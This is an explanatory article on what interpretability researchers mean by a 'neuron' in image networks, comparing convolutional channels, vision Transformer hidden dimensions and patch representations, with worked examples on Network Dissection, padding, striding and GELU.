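# Defining a neuron in vision networks: convolutional channels, Transformer hidden dimensions and patch representations

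## What counts as a neuron in an image network

An image network is a neural network that takes a picture as input, usually to assign it to a class such as "peacock" or "ski resort". It computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the class. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, look for links between these activations and things people recognise in pictures, such as wheels, snow or the colour blue. To do so, they have to decide which activations to group together as one part of the network. Most of them call this part a neuron, but they do not all use the word for the same part.

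*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), a paper on tracing concepts from layer to layer, defines a neuron in both main kinds of image network as "the smallest unit encoding spatial information". In a convolutional neural network (CNN), this is a channel, the output of one convolutional filter at every position of the image. In a Transformer, it is a hidden dimension, one coordinate of the vectors the network computes, taken across all positions. Either kind of neuron has a grid of values for each image, called its activation map.

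The definition makes the channel the smallest unit only if "encoding spatial information" means keeping a map of the image. A single value in the activation map is smaller and also carries some spatial information, since its place in the grid ties it to a region of the picture, but anything smaller than a channel has lost part of the map. Kwon and colleagues do not spell this out, but their practice fits it. To show what a neuron responds to, they enlarge its activation map to the size of the picture and crop the region where the values are high, which they could not do with a single value.

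### What a convolutional layer produces

The word "neuron" is unambiguous in the simplest networks, where each neuron corresponds to one row of a layer's weight matrix and outputs one number. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of class notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives the example of a layer with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products to get 0.666, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

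A convolutional layer does the same arithmetic many times over with the same weights. Its input is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth; for a colour photograph the depth is three (red, green and blue). A filter is a small window of weights, often 3 × 3 positions, that reaches through the full depth of the block. The layer sets the filter down at one position, multiplies and adds, records the result, moves the filter along and repeats. If B is the input block and w the weights of filter k, then, leaving out the bias and any normalisation, the value at position (x, y) is

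A(k, x, y) = ReLU( Σ w(c, i, j) · B(c, x + i, y + j) ),

where the sum runs over every input channel c and every offset (i, j) in the window. All the values for one k make up one channel. A layer with C filters produces C such maps of height H and width W, and so its output is a block of C × H × W numbers.

ResNet-50, a CNN that interpretability papers often use, shows how many channels and positions an image network can have. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it on crops of 224 × 224 pixels in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its blocks are grouped into four stages. The first stage outputs 256 channels on a grid of 56 × 56 positions. At each later stage, the grid's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles, so the last stage outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The network then averages each of these channels over the grid and computes its 1,000 class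 scores from the 2,048 averages.

Each block in a ResNet adds its input to its result, which He and colleagues do channel by channel. At the end of a block, channel 17 therefore usually holds the output of the block's last filter number 17 plus whatever channel 17 held at the block's input, so calling it "the output of one filter" is not quite accurate. Where the number of channels changes, they can insert an extra linear map to make the sizes match. Kwon and colleagues take their ResNet-50 neurons from these blocks.

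### What a vision Transformer produces

Transformers were developed for language processing, where they operate on sequences of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, turned an image into a sequence by cutting it into square patches. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of fixed length D. The network then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that differs for each position in the sequence, because the patch vectors do not otherwise encode their order.

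Each of these vectors is a token. The 196 that start from patches are patch tokens. The network adds a class token in front of them, making a sequence of 197 tokens. The class token starts from a learned vector instead of part of the image, and the final classifier uses only this token to make its prediction.

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, twelve of them in the Base model. A block has two steps, and each adds its result to what was there before:

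z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z stands for all the token vectors, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the step. Attention mixes information between tokens by computing, for each one, a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It expands the vector with one linear map, applies a smooth function similar to ReLU, and returns the vector to length D with a second linear map. Every step adds its output to z, so z, which later writers call the residual stream, is a running sum from the first layer to the last.

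Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP layers in a Vision Transformer are local, like a convolution, and apply the same operation at each position. Attention is global, so after even one block, the vector at a patch in the top left corner can depend on pixels in the bottom right.

"Hidden dimension" can therefore mean at least two things, including a dimension of the residual stream and a hidden unit in an MLP. In ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, the residual stream has D = 768 dimensions, while each MLP has 3,072 hidden units between its two linear maps. Kwon and colleagues use MLP hidden units as their Transformer neurons in *Granular Concept Circuits*. According to the appendix, they record activations after the first linear layer of the feed-forward network, in a ViT-B/32 among other models, because earlier studies had found human-interpretable concepts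 there. In *LINE*, a method for labelling neurons, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) instead use the 768 dimensions of the encoder's output in a ViT-B/16. Both papers use the word "neuron", so a reader comparing their labels has to know that the labels belong to different kinds of object.

An MLP hidden unit has its own row of weights, which the network applies to each of the 197 tokens, much as a 1 × 1 convolutional filter passes over a grid. A dimension of the residual stream has no row of its own, and its value after the last block is the sum of the patch's starting value and 24 additions, twelve from attention and twelve from MLPs.

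### One array and four ways to cut it

In both convolutional networks and vision Transformers, a layer's output can be arranged as an array with a row for each position and a column for each channel or hidden dimension. This array has 49 rows and 2,048 columns for ResNet-50's last stage, and 197 rows and 768 columns for the residual stream of ViT-B/16. The competing definitions of a neuron refer to different parts of this array.

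If a layer's activations are arranged with one row per position and one column per channel or hidden dimension, a single entry is a position-specific unit. A column is a neuron under the paired definition and contains its full activation map. In a Transformer, the column also has an entry for the class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. A row is a patch representation, which is everything the layer holds at one position. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, base their explanations on rows, which they call pointwise feature vectors, and they count a Transformer token as such a vector.

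The fourth unit, a direction, is a weighted sum of columns, with weights that are either chosen or learned. Its value at a position is the sum of that row's entries, each multiplied by its column's weight. A column is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses the word "neuron" for convenience, but its theory also covers directions.

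*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) treats the output of a layer in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as a cube that can be sliced by position or by channel. Either slice loses information. Slicing by position shows where in a picture of a Labrador the evidence for "Labrador retriever" lies, but cannot separate the many concepts present at that position. Slicing by channel shows that a detector for floppy ears contributed, without showing where the ears were. A single entry in the cube, which is one channel at one position, keeps both kinds of information. However, a layer has tens of thousands of entries, compared with hundreds of channels, and the article describes even hundreds as potentially too many for a person to look through. Its compromise is to compute a small number of groups that combine positions and channels, but these have to be recomputed for each image.

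### The disagreement over the word

In a convolutional network, Feucht and Bau call the filter a neuron and the feature map its output, as do most of the papers they discuss. They note that some researchers instead call the feature map a "channel" and use "neuron" for one (x, y) position within it.

Several papers use "neuron" in the narrower sense, for a single unit at one position in one channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, identifies a neuron by three indices, two for position and one for channel, and a channel by the channel index alone. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows the same convention. So do Kim and colleagues, who define a patch representation as "the vector of neurons along the channel axis", which makes each neuron one entry of the array. Even papers that distinguish neurons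 from channels do not always do so consistently. *Feature Visualization* optimized most of its images to activate a whole channel, and one of its captions identifies "a particular neuron" by a layer and a single unit number, with no position.

Both usages are reasonable. The narrow one keeps the textbook idea of a neuron as a unit that takes in many numbers and outputs one. It is also the only one under which "this neuron was active" is a complete statement about an image. For a channel, the statement must also specify where it was active or how the values at all positions were combined.

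The broad usage rests on shared weights. The 49 entries of a channel in ResNet-50's last stage come from one set of weights applied at 49 places, so whatever pattern the filter picks out at one place it picks out at the others, apart from effects at the image border. It would be odd to discover a snow detector 49 times and report 49 discoveries. For labelling, this seems to me the better argument, 

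though it is weaker in a Transformer. There an MLP hidden unit also applies one set of weights to every token, but the tokens carry position embeddings, so its inputs can differ from place to place even where the picture does not.

### Counting the units for one image

The number of things to explain differs between definitions by a factor equal to the number of positions. The figures below are for one 224 × 224 pixel image and follow from the networks' published sizes. The number of positions is also the number of patch representations, and includes the class token for the Transformers.

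| Layer | Positions | Channels or hidden dimensions | Position-specific units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last stage | 49 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| ViT-B/16, residual stream after one block | 197 | 768 | 151,296 |
| ViT-B/16, MLP hidden units in one block | 197 | 3,072 | 605,184 |
| ViT-B/32, MLP hidden units in one block | 50 | 3,072 | 153,600 |

Directions have no row in the table because nothing in the architecture fixes their number. A researcher can learn ten or a hundred thousand.

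The 16 blocks of ResNet-50 output a total of 15,104 channels, which contain about 5.5 million position-specific units. The number of channels per block rises with depth, while the number of units falls. A block in the first stage has 256 channels and 802,816 units, and a block in the last stage has 2,048 channels and 100,352 units. Most of ResNet-50's neurons are therefore in its early layers under the narrow definition, which counts each unit as a neuron, but not under the broad one, which counts each channel.

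The trained network fixes the number of columns, but the number of entries also depends on the size of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned their Large model with 16-pixel patches on 512-pixel images, which raised the number of tokens from 197 to 1,025 but left the number of residual dimensions at 1,024. A label on one of those dimensions refers to the same thing at both image sizes, whereas the entry in the fifth row and third column of the grid covers a different part of the scene at the larger size.

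### Concepts, and two meanings of attribution

Researchers want to label these units with concepts, which are properties that people can recognise and name, such as objects, parts, textures or colours. Kwon and colleagues describe concepts as meaningful representations that humans can comprehend, which places them inside the network. Yan and colleagues instead define a concept independently of any network, as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. The function for "snow" returns a value near 1 for a ski slope and near 0 for a desert.

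Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a concept as a family of input patterns that share a common effect on a neuron, so changing the unit may change the family. If adding a concept to an image lowers a neuron's activation, they say that the neuron encodes the concept's absence in that image. Their example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly because the snout of another breed is missing. A search for the inputs that most activate a neuron would miss such a case.

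Connecting concepts and units is usually called "concept attribution", which covers two tasks. One is to assign a concept to a unit. Yan and colleagues write this as a search through a set C of candidate concepts for the concept c that maximises a similarity sim(f, c) with the unit f, estimated on test images. The similarity might be the share of images on which a thresholded f matches c. *LINE* does this with an open vocabulary. A language model generates concepts, an image generator illustrates them, and each concept's score is the neuron's mean activation on its illustrations.

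The other task is to divide an output among units that already represent concepts. One version, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls channel attribution, estimates how much each detector contributed to the final classification. An entry's estimated contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If an entry in a "floppy ear" channel has the value 3, and each unit of increase adds 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its estimated contribution is 0.6. The channel's contribution is the sum over all positions. Kim and colleagues measure this kind of influence between concepts in two layers, so the "output" is itself a concept in the later layer.

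How closely a unit matches a concept doesn't determine how much it contributes to a class score. A channel may match "snow" almost perfectly and still add nothing to the score for "ski resort" if the later layers give it no weight. Another channel may contribute heavily without matching any concept that people can name.

The definition of a neuron matters more for matching neurons to concepts than for estimating their contributions. Linear contribution estimates add up, so a researcher can compute them for single entries and then sum them by column or row. In matching, an image-level concept has one value per image, while a channel has a grid of values. Yan and colleagues note that existing work often pools the grid, by taking its average or maximum, before comparing the two. A label such as "snow" then applies to the channel together with the pooling rule.

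## The convolutional channel as a unit

A label such as "snow" describes a whole channel only if the channel responds to the same thing at every position. Convolution gives a reason to expect this, because it applies the same filter weights everywhere. In its formula, the position (x, y) appears in the input term, B(c, x + i, y + j), but not in the weights, w(c, i, j). A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights. Without weight sharing, the channel would need a separate filter at each position, which on a 56 × 56 grid would take about 1.8 million weights.

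The main argument for treating the channel as one unit is that training can only adjust the 576 weights for all positions together. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes convolution as building in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in an image.

### Equivariance and the receptive field

Suppose the picture moves a positions to the right and b positions down, so that the new input is B′(c, x, y) = B(c, x − a, y − b). Substituting this into the formula gives

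A′(k, x, y) = ReLU( Σ w(c, i, j) · B(c, x − a + i, y − b + j) ) = A(k, x − a, y − b).

When the picture shifts, the activation map shifts by the same amount and does not otherwise change. This property is called translation equivariance, or shift equivariance. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) defines it as getting the same result whether the shift comes before or after the computation. Activation maps should be equivariant. The predicted class, such as "ski resort", should meet the stronger condition of invariance, which means that it does not change at all when the picture moves.

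The receptive field of an activation is the region of the picture that can affect it. It is 3 pixels wide after one 3 × 3 layer and 5 pixels wide after a second. A layer's stride is the distance its window moves between outputs. A layer with a window k positions wide adds (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides to the receptive field's width in pixels. VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, halves its grid four times before the last group of these layers. An activation in its last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Each of the 14 × 14 positions in that layer's map can depend on most of the picture.

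Equivariance therefore describes how the map shifts when the image shifts, but gives much less information about where in the image the evidence lies. A high value in the top left of a deep channel's map may come from snow some distance from that corner.

### How "unit" came to mean a whole channel

Early convolutional networks had the same shared weights, but researchers described them in different terms. In the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980, each cell had one position, and all the cells in a plane shared one pattern of input connections. Yann LeCun and his colleagues kept this arrangement in the networks they trained to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, where a unit had one position and a feature map was a plane of units with the same weights.

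Fukushima chose the design for recognition, not labelling. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) quotes his statement that the final response "is not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all".

Interpretability researchers later used "unit" for the whole plane. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) refers to "unit k" and its activation map, which makes the unit a channel. The same description also uses the older meaning, a single entry in the map, when it mentions the centre of each unit's receptive field, since a channel has a different receptive field at every position. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu et al., 2020) states the broad definition explicitly, saying that a unit outputs a signal at every image position.

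### How Network Dissection labels a channel

Network Dissection tests whether a channel can pick out the pixels that belong to a concept. Bau and colleagues built the data set for this test, Broden, by combining several existing collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. The procedure needs no further training and has five steps.

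1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the channel's activation maps.
2. Pool the values from all images and positions, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between grid positions, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. The marked pixels are the channel's mask.
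4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's label by the number in either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Accept the channel as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and give it the concept with that score.

The sums in the fourth step run over the whole data set, leaving out images that have no label of the concept's type. An invented example uses three images and the concept "snow". In the first image, the mask covers 3,000 pixels and the snow label covers 10,000, with 2,400 in common, so the union is 10,600. The second has 6,000 pixels of snow and no mask. The third has no snow, but the mask covers 1,000 pixels of white cloud. The total intersection is 2,400 and the total union is 17,600, which gives an IoU of 0.136. The channel would count as a snow detector even though its mask covers none of the snow in the second image.

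An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the mask and the label each cover 10,000 pixels, an overlap of about 770 pixels meets it, so more than 90% of the mask can lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the label on any one channel.

The threshold also excludes concepts that cover too many pixels. Since the mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, its IoU with a colour that covers a fifth of them cannot be much above 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if every pixel in the mask has that colour. To pass, a colour can cover at most about one eighth of all pixels in the data set.

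### How many channels it could label

To check the method, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, trained to classify scenes. In an earlier study, people had written short descriptions of its channels after seeing the image patches that activated each one most. New raters then judged whether the descriptions fitted. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, groups the channels whose descriptions were accepted by type.

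| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All accepted channels | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Channels in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

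These are channels for which people accepted a human description, not channels that passed the IoU cut-off. Among them, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. In the last layer, 194 of 256 channels had an accepted description, and 114 of those descriptions were for objects.

Raters then judged the automatic labels for the same channels. In the last layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Within the last layer, the automatic method did worst on textures, where raters accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to a lack of suitable colour and texture concepts in Broden. The raters saw only 15 images per channel, with the most active regions highlighted, so they mostly judged whether a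 label fit the channel's strongest responses, not its moderate ones.

The experiments also give some evidence that training, and not just the labelling method, assigns concepts to channels. Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer after a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them. But when Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 channels in that layer kept their concept. Channel 15, for example, went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A channel's label therefore applies only to one set of trained weights.

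### What later versions changed

The 2020 version of Network Dissection raised the share of values above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the maximum area a concept can cover and still pass. It also replaced Broden's labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that predicts which concept is present at each pixel. This let Bau and colleagues score channels against 1,825 concepts on images that nobody had labelled by hand.

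In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found channels matching 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several channels can match the same one. The counts cannot be compared directly with those in the AlexNet table, because the networks differ and the "part" category had widened to include the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object class.

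A channel's low score may partly reflect errors by the segmentation model, whose mean IoU was 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. Bau and colleagues checked one channel's label without that model. Channel 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%, although the network had never received airplane labels. They applied a simple threshold to the highest value in its activation map to separate two airplane classes from the other classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so the channel detected whether an airplane was present much better than its IoU alone would suggest.

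Both versions choose labels from a fixed list, so a channel that responds to something outside the list gets a poor score or a substitute label. Network Dissection labeled one AlexNet channel "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". *LINE* uses an open vocabulary instead of a fixed list.

### Padding lets a channel carry position

The second step of Network Dissection uses one threshold for all positions, which is valid only if a channel's values mean the same thing everywhere. The equivariance proof above makes a similar assumption, that the input continues past the edge of the image and moves with it. But real images end at their borders, and most CNNs pad each layer's input with zeros so that the filter can also be applied there. These zeros stay in place when the image moves.

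The same weights can produce different results depending on where a bright pixel appears. For example, in a row of five positions, a filter three positions wide with weights 0, 0 and 1 makes each output a copy of the input on its right. A bright pixel at position 5 produces an output of 1 at position 4. The same pixel at position 1 would produce its output at position 0, which does not exist, so all five outputs are zero and the channel's maximum is 0 instead of 1.

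Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and a maximum over the map to classify whether an image patch was in the top left or the bottom right, and it did so perfectly. They then tested deeper networks with increasingly wide black margins around the two locations. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could still distinguish the two locations 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in a 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach the whole image.

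Networks trained only to classify objects also encode position in the image. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze such networks and trained one small convolutional layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their activations. The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. The same layer reached only 0.012 when given the image directly, so the position information came from the frozen networks. When the layer was given activations from one block of VGG-16 at a time, the correlation rose from 0.101 for the first block to 0.657 for the last.

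When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation fell to 0.381. They had trained the network with padding, so some of the drop may come from disrupting its activations in general. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that zero padding leads networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

These results concern whole layers. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for position in individual channels. They placed small pictures on a grid of up to 7 × 7 locations and trained a ResNet-18 whose last layer had one channel per location. Each channel's average over its map was the score for its location, and the network found the right location every time. It did equally well when the padding repeated or mirrored the values at the edge instead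 of adding zeros. A channel's average contains no coordinates, but it can still depend on where the object was. Because the network was trained specifically to report location, the experiment is better evidence of what channels can do than of what they usually do.

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, estimated how common such channels are in ordinary classifiers. For each filter of at least 3 × 3, they compared the distribution of activations along each border with the distribution in the centre. To separate border detectors from general edge detectors, they also compared the border with only the most extreme values in the centre. About 2% of the filters passed both tests:

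- 81 in ResNet-50
- 138 in MobileNetV3
- 58 in GoogLeNet

About three quarters of them responded to just one side of the picture. In the examples shown, the border response disappeared when mirrored values replaced the zeros.

The 2% depends on how strict the test is. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the ResNet-50 count from 81 to 193. The test also misses channels that receive border information from an earlier layer. One such channel in ResNet-50 responds along the second row from the top, where its own 3 × 3 window does not touch the padding.

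A channel that detects the left border applies the same weights everywhere, but its pattern occurs in only one place, so "left border" would be an accurate label. Network Dissection cannot give it that label because Broden has no concepts for places in the frame. The single threshold may also distort the masks of other channels. It keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's values, which is about one position per image on a 14 × 14 map, while the border has 52 positions. If a snow channel has somewhat raised values along the border, its mask may therefore consist mostly of border pixels.

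For other channels, padding changes the response to an object they are supposed to detect. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, studied a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. Averaging its activation maps over many scenes revealed lines that matched nothing in the pictures. The same lines appeared when the input was all zeros, which pointed to padding as the cause. When a clearly visible light fell within one of the affected bands, the detection score was 7%, and moving the scene up or down made the light detectable again. Changing the padding method also let the detector find lights in the former blind spots. The channels' response to a traffic light therefore depended on its position, even though their weights were the same everywhere.

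### Striding makes the response depend on alignment

Equivariance also fails away from the border, because most CNNs skip positions to shrink their maps. Zhang gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each non-overlapping pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one position, and wrapping the value that falls off one end around to the other, gives 1, 1, 1, 1. This result isn't a shifted copy of the first and has a different average.

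A layer with a stride of 2 is exactly equivariant only to shifts of an even number of positions, and each further such layer doubles the required shift. ResNet-50 reduces 224 pixels to 7 positions along each side, a factor of 32. Its last stage is therefore exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, which is one shift in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss put the figure at one in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2.

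Azulay and Weiss describe a channel that responds only when a part is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of 2, it responds when the part is centred on an even pixel and misses it on an odd one. A channel with a broader response can still give the same total over the map, even though its individual values change. In their tests, moving a picture by one pixel changed the predicted class up to about 30% of the time. The rate was highest for small pictures placed in a black frame and much lower for ordinary crops.

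Zhang's remedy is to blur the map before skipping positions. In the example above, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. Blurring raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the filter, and made its predictions more stable. Azulay and Weiss consider blurring only a partial solution. Other researchers choose which positions to keep based on the picture. This can make the predicted class perfectly stable under whole-pixel shifts, but *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that it does not guarantee equivariance inside the network. A stable class is therefore not evidence that the channels behave as uniform detectors.

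Striding is a less serious problem for labelling than padding is. Objects in a large data set align with the sampling grid in many different ways, so the effect of alignment on a channel's IoU should mostly average out. Alignment can still affect a claim about a single picture. For example, if a snow channel has a low value in one photograph, shifting the photograph by one pixel might raise it.

### Reading a channel inside a residual block

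In a ResNet, "the activation of channel 17" can also refer to several numbers. At the end of a ResNet-50 block, the last convolution produces a value for each channel, and batch normalisation rescales it using statistics from training. The network then adds the block's input and applies ReLU. A researcher can read the channel after any of these four steps.

Suppose the normalised value at one position is −0.8 and channel 17 of the block's input is 1.5 there. The sum is 0.7, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Someone reading the block's output sees an active channel and may label it, even though the activation came from earlier blocks and this block's filter lowered it. If the input had been 0.3, the sum would have been −0.5 and the output zero.

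The argument for treating a channel as a unit still partly applies after the addition. Each filter that contributes to the sum uses the same weights at every position, so the sum also follows one rule across the map. However, a label for the block's output describes the combined effect of several layers, and only activations measured before the addition isolate the last filter.

ReLU matters less to Network Dissection than the addition does. It leaves positive values unchanged, so the same grid positions exceed a positive threshold before and after it. Reading channels before or after ReLU makes more difference to studies that use low values. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recorded negative activations, so they read their channels before ReLU. The values of one of their border detectors in ResNet-50 cluster around −10 and −4 along the left and right edges, a split they trace to the corners.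 Unless normalisation first moved these values above zero, ReLU would set both clusters to zero.

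## The Transformer hidden dimension as a unit

The argument for treating a convolutional channel as one unit is that its weights are shared across positions. This argument also holds within a single layer of a vision Transformer, which applies the same weights to every token, even though the model has no sliding filters after its first step. The analogy between tokens and positions in a CNN's feature map is weaker, and "hidden dimension" can refer to several different sets of numbers.

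### A feed-forward layer is a 1 × 1 convolution

The first linear map in a block's MLP takes one token at a time. Let z(d, t) be dimension d of token t after layer normalisation, and let w(k, d) be the weight that hidden unit k gives to that dimension. The unit's value at token t is

h(k, t) = GELU( Σ w(k, d) · z(d, t) + b(k) ),

where the sum runs over all dimensions d, b(k) is a bias, and GELU is the smooth function that most vision Transformers use where a CNN uses ReLU. The token number t appears in the input but not in the weights or the bias. This is the formula for a convolution with a window one position wide, with tokens in place of positions and hidden dimensions in place of input channels. In ViT-B/16, each hidden unit has 768 such weights.

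A small example shows how this produces an activation map. An image has four patches in a 2 × 2 grid, each represented by a two-dimensional token, and a hidden unit has weights (1, −2) and no bias. The example omits layer normalisation.

| Patch | Token | Before GELU | After GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 1) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.84 |
| Top right | (1, 1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.16 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0.00 |
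| Bottom right | (4, 0) | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4.00 |

The four values, arranged in their original grid positions, form a map that peaks at the bottom right. A researcher can enlarge this map to the size of the picture and crop the bright region, as with a channel.

The MLP shares weights more strictly than an ordinary convolution in that it is equivariant to every rearrangement of the tokens, not only to shifts. Swapping any two tokens swaps their values and changes nothing else. Because the MLP's window is one position wide and visits every token, it has none of the zero padding or strides that make a CNN channel harder to interpret.

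Striding occurs once, in the step that cuts the picture into patches. This step is a convolution with a 16 × 16 window that moves 16 pixels at a time. It is exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of 16 pixels in both directions, which is one shift in 256. If an eye lies within one patch, shifting the picture by eight pixels can split the eye between two patches, and every later layer then starts from different tokens.

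Layer normalisation doesn't affect the argument, because it works on each token separately and uses the same learned scale and offset for all of them. It does remove information about the overall size of a token's values, so an MLP hidden unit responds to their relative sizes. Doubling every value in a token barely changes its normalised vector, and the unit's output stays almost the same. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet uses fixed statistics, so a stronger input can still produce a stronger response.

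### What GELU does to the map

GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An input of 1 becomes about 0.84, and an input of −1 becomes about −0.16. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, and large negative ones end up near zero. In between, the output reaches a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75.

Because of the dip, GELU can reverse the order of low values. In the example, the bottom-left patch has the lowest value before GELU, but the top-right patch has the lowest value after it. High values keep their order, so the patch with the strongest response is the same before and after GELU if at least one value is positive.

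GELU can, however, change how images rank by mean activation. The four values in the example have a mean of 0 before GELU and 1.17 after it. If a second image gives 0.5 at all four patches, its mean is 0.5 before GELU and 0.35 after it, so it ranks higher than the first image before GELU but lower afterwards. A hidden unit's "most activating images" can therefore depend on whether the researcher recorded activations before or after the nonlinearity.

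### Attention brings in the rest of the picture

An MLP processes each token separately, as a 1 × 1 convolution does, but the tokens can already contain information from other patches. An attention step comes before the first MLP, so even the hidden units of the first block can depend on the whole image.

If an attention step in the example added half of the bottom-right token to the top-right one, the top-right token would become (1, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (3, 1), and the unit's value there would rise from −1 to 1. The map would show a response at the top right even though no pixel in that patch had changed. Every map of a hidden dimension therefore depends on how much each token still describes its own patch, which is a property of the whole vector and not of one dimension.

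Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, also distinguish the patch embedding from the layers after it. They describe a neuron in the patch embedding, which they number layer 0, as holding only local information about one patch, and a neuron from layer 1 on as holding global information about the entire image. To picture a neuron at layer 1, they multiply each patch's layer-0 picture by the attention weight that connects that patch to the neuron's own, then lay out the results as an image. They repeat the weighting for higher layers. In the resulting pictures, a neuron at a background patch also shows traces of an object elsewhere in the scene, though these are fainter than the traces for neurons at the object's own patches.

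These pictures simplify the network considerably. The method averages the attention weights over all heads (the parallel attention computations within a block) and builds dimension j at one layer only from dimension j at the layer below. In the actual network, attention mixes the dimensions through learned linear maps, and the MLP mixes them again. A picture for "filter 3" several blocks up is therefore better evidence of which patches attention connects than of what the third dimension computes.

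In a standard ViT, each token can attend to the whole image, but not every image Transformer works this way. The Swin Transformer, which Kwon and colleagues also study, restricts attention to small windows, so the area of the image that a token can draw on grows from block to block. In this respect, Swin's hidden dimensions are closer to a CNN's channels.

### Position embeddings and the class token

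Position embeddings also make a unit's value depend on position. Let e(t) be the position embedding that the network adds to token t. A unit computed from the tokens just after this addition would gain the term Σ w(d) · e(d, t), which depends on the token's position and not on the image. With weights (1, −2), a patch (3, 1) gives 1 where the position embedding is (0, 0) and −1 where it is (0, 1).

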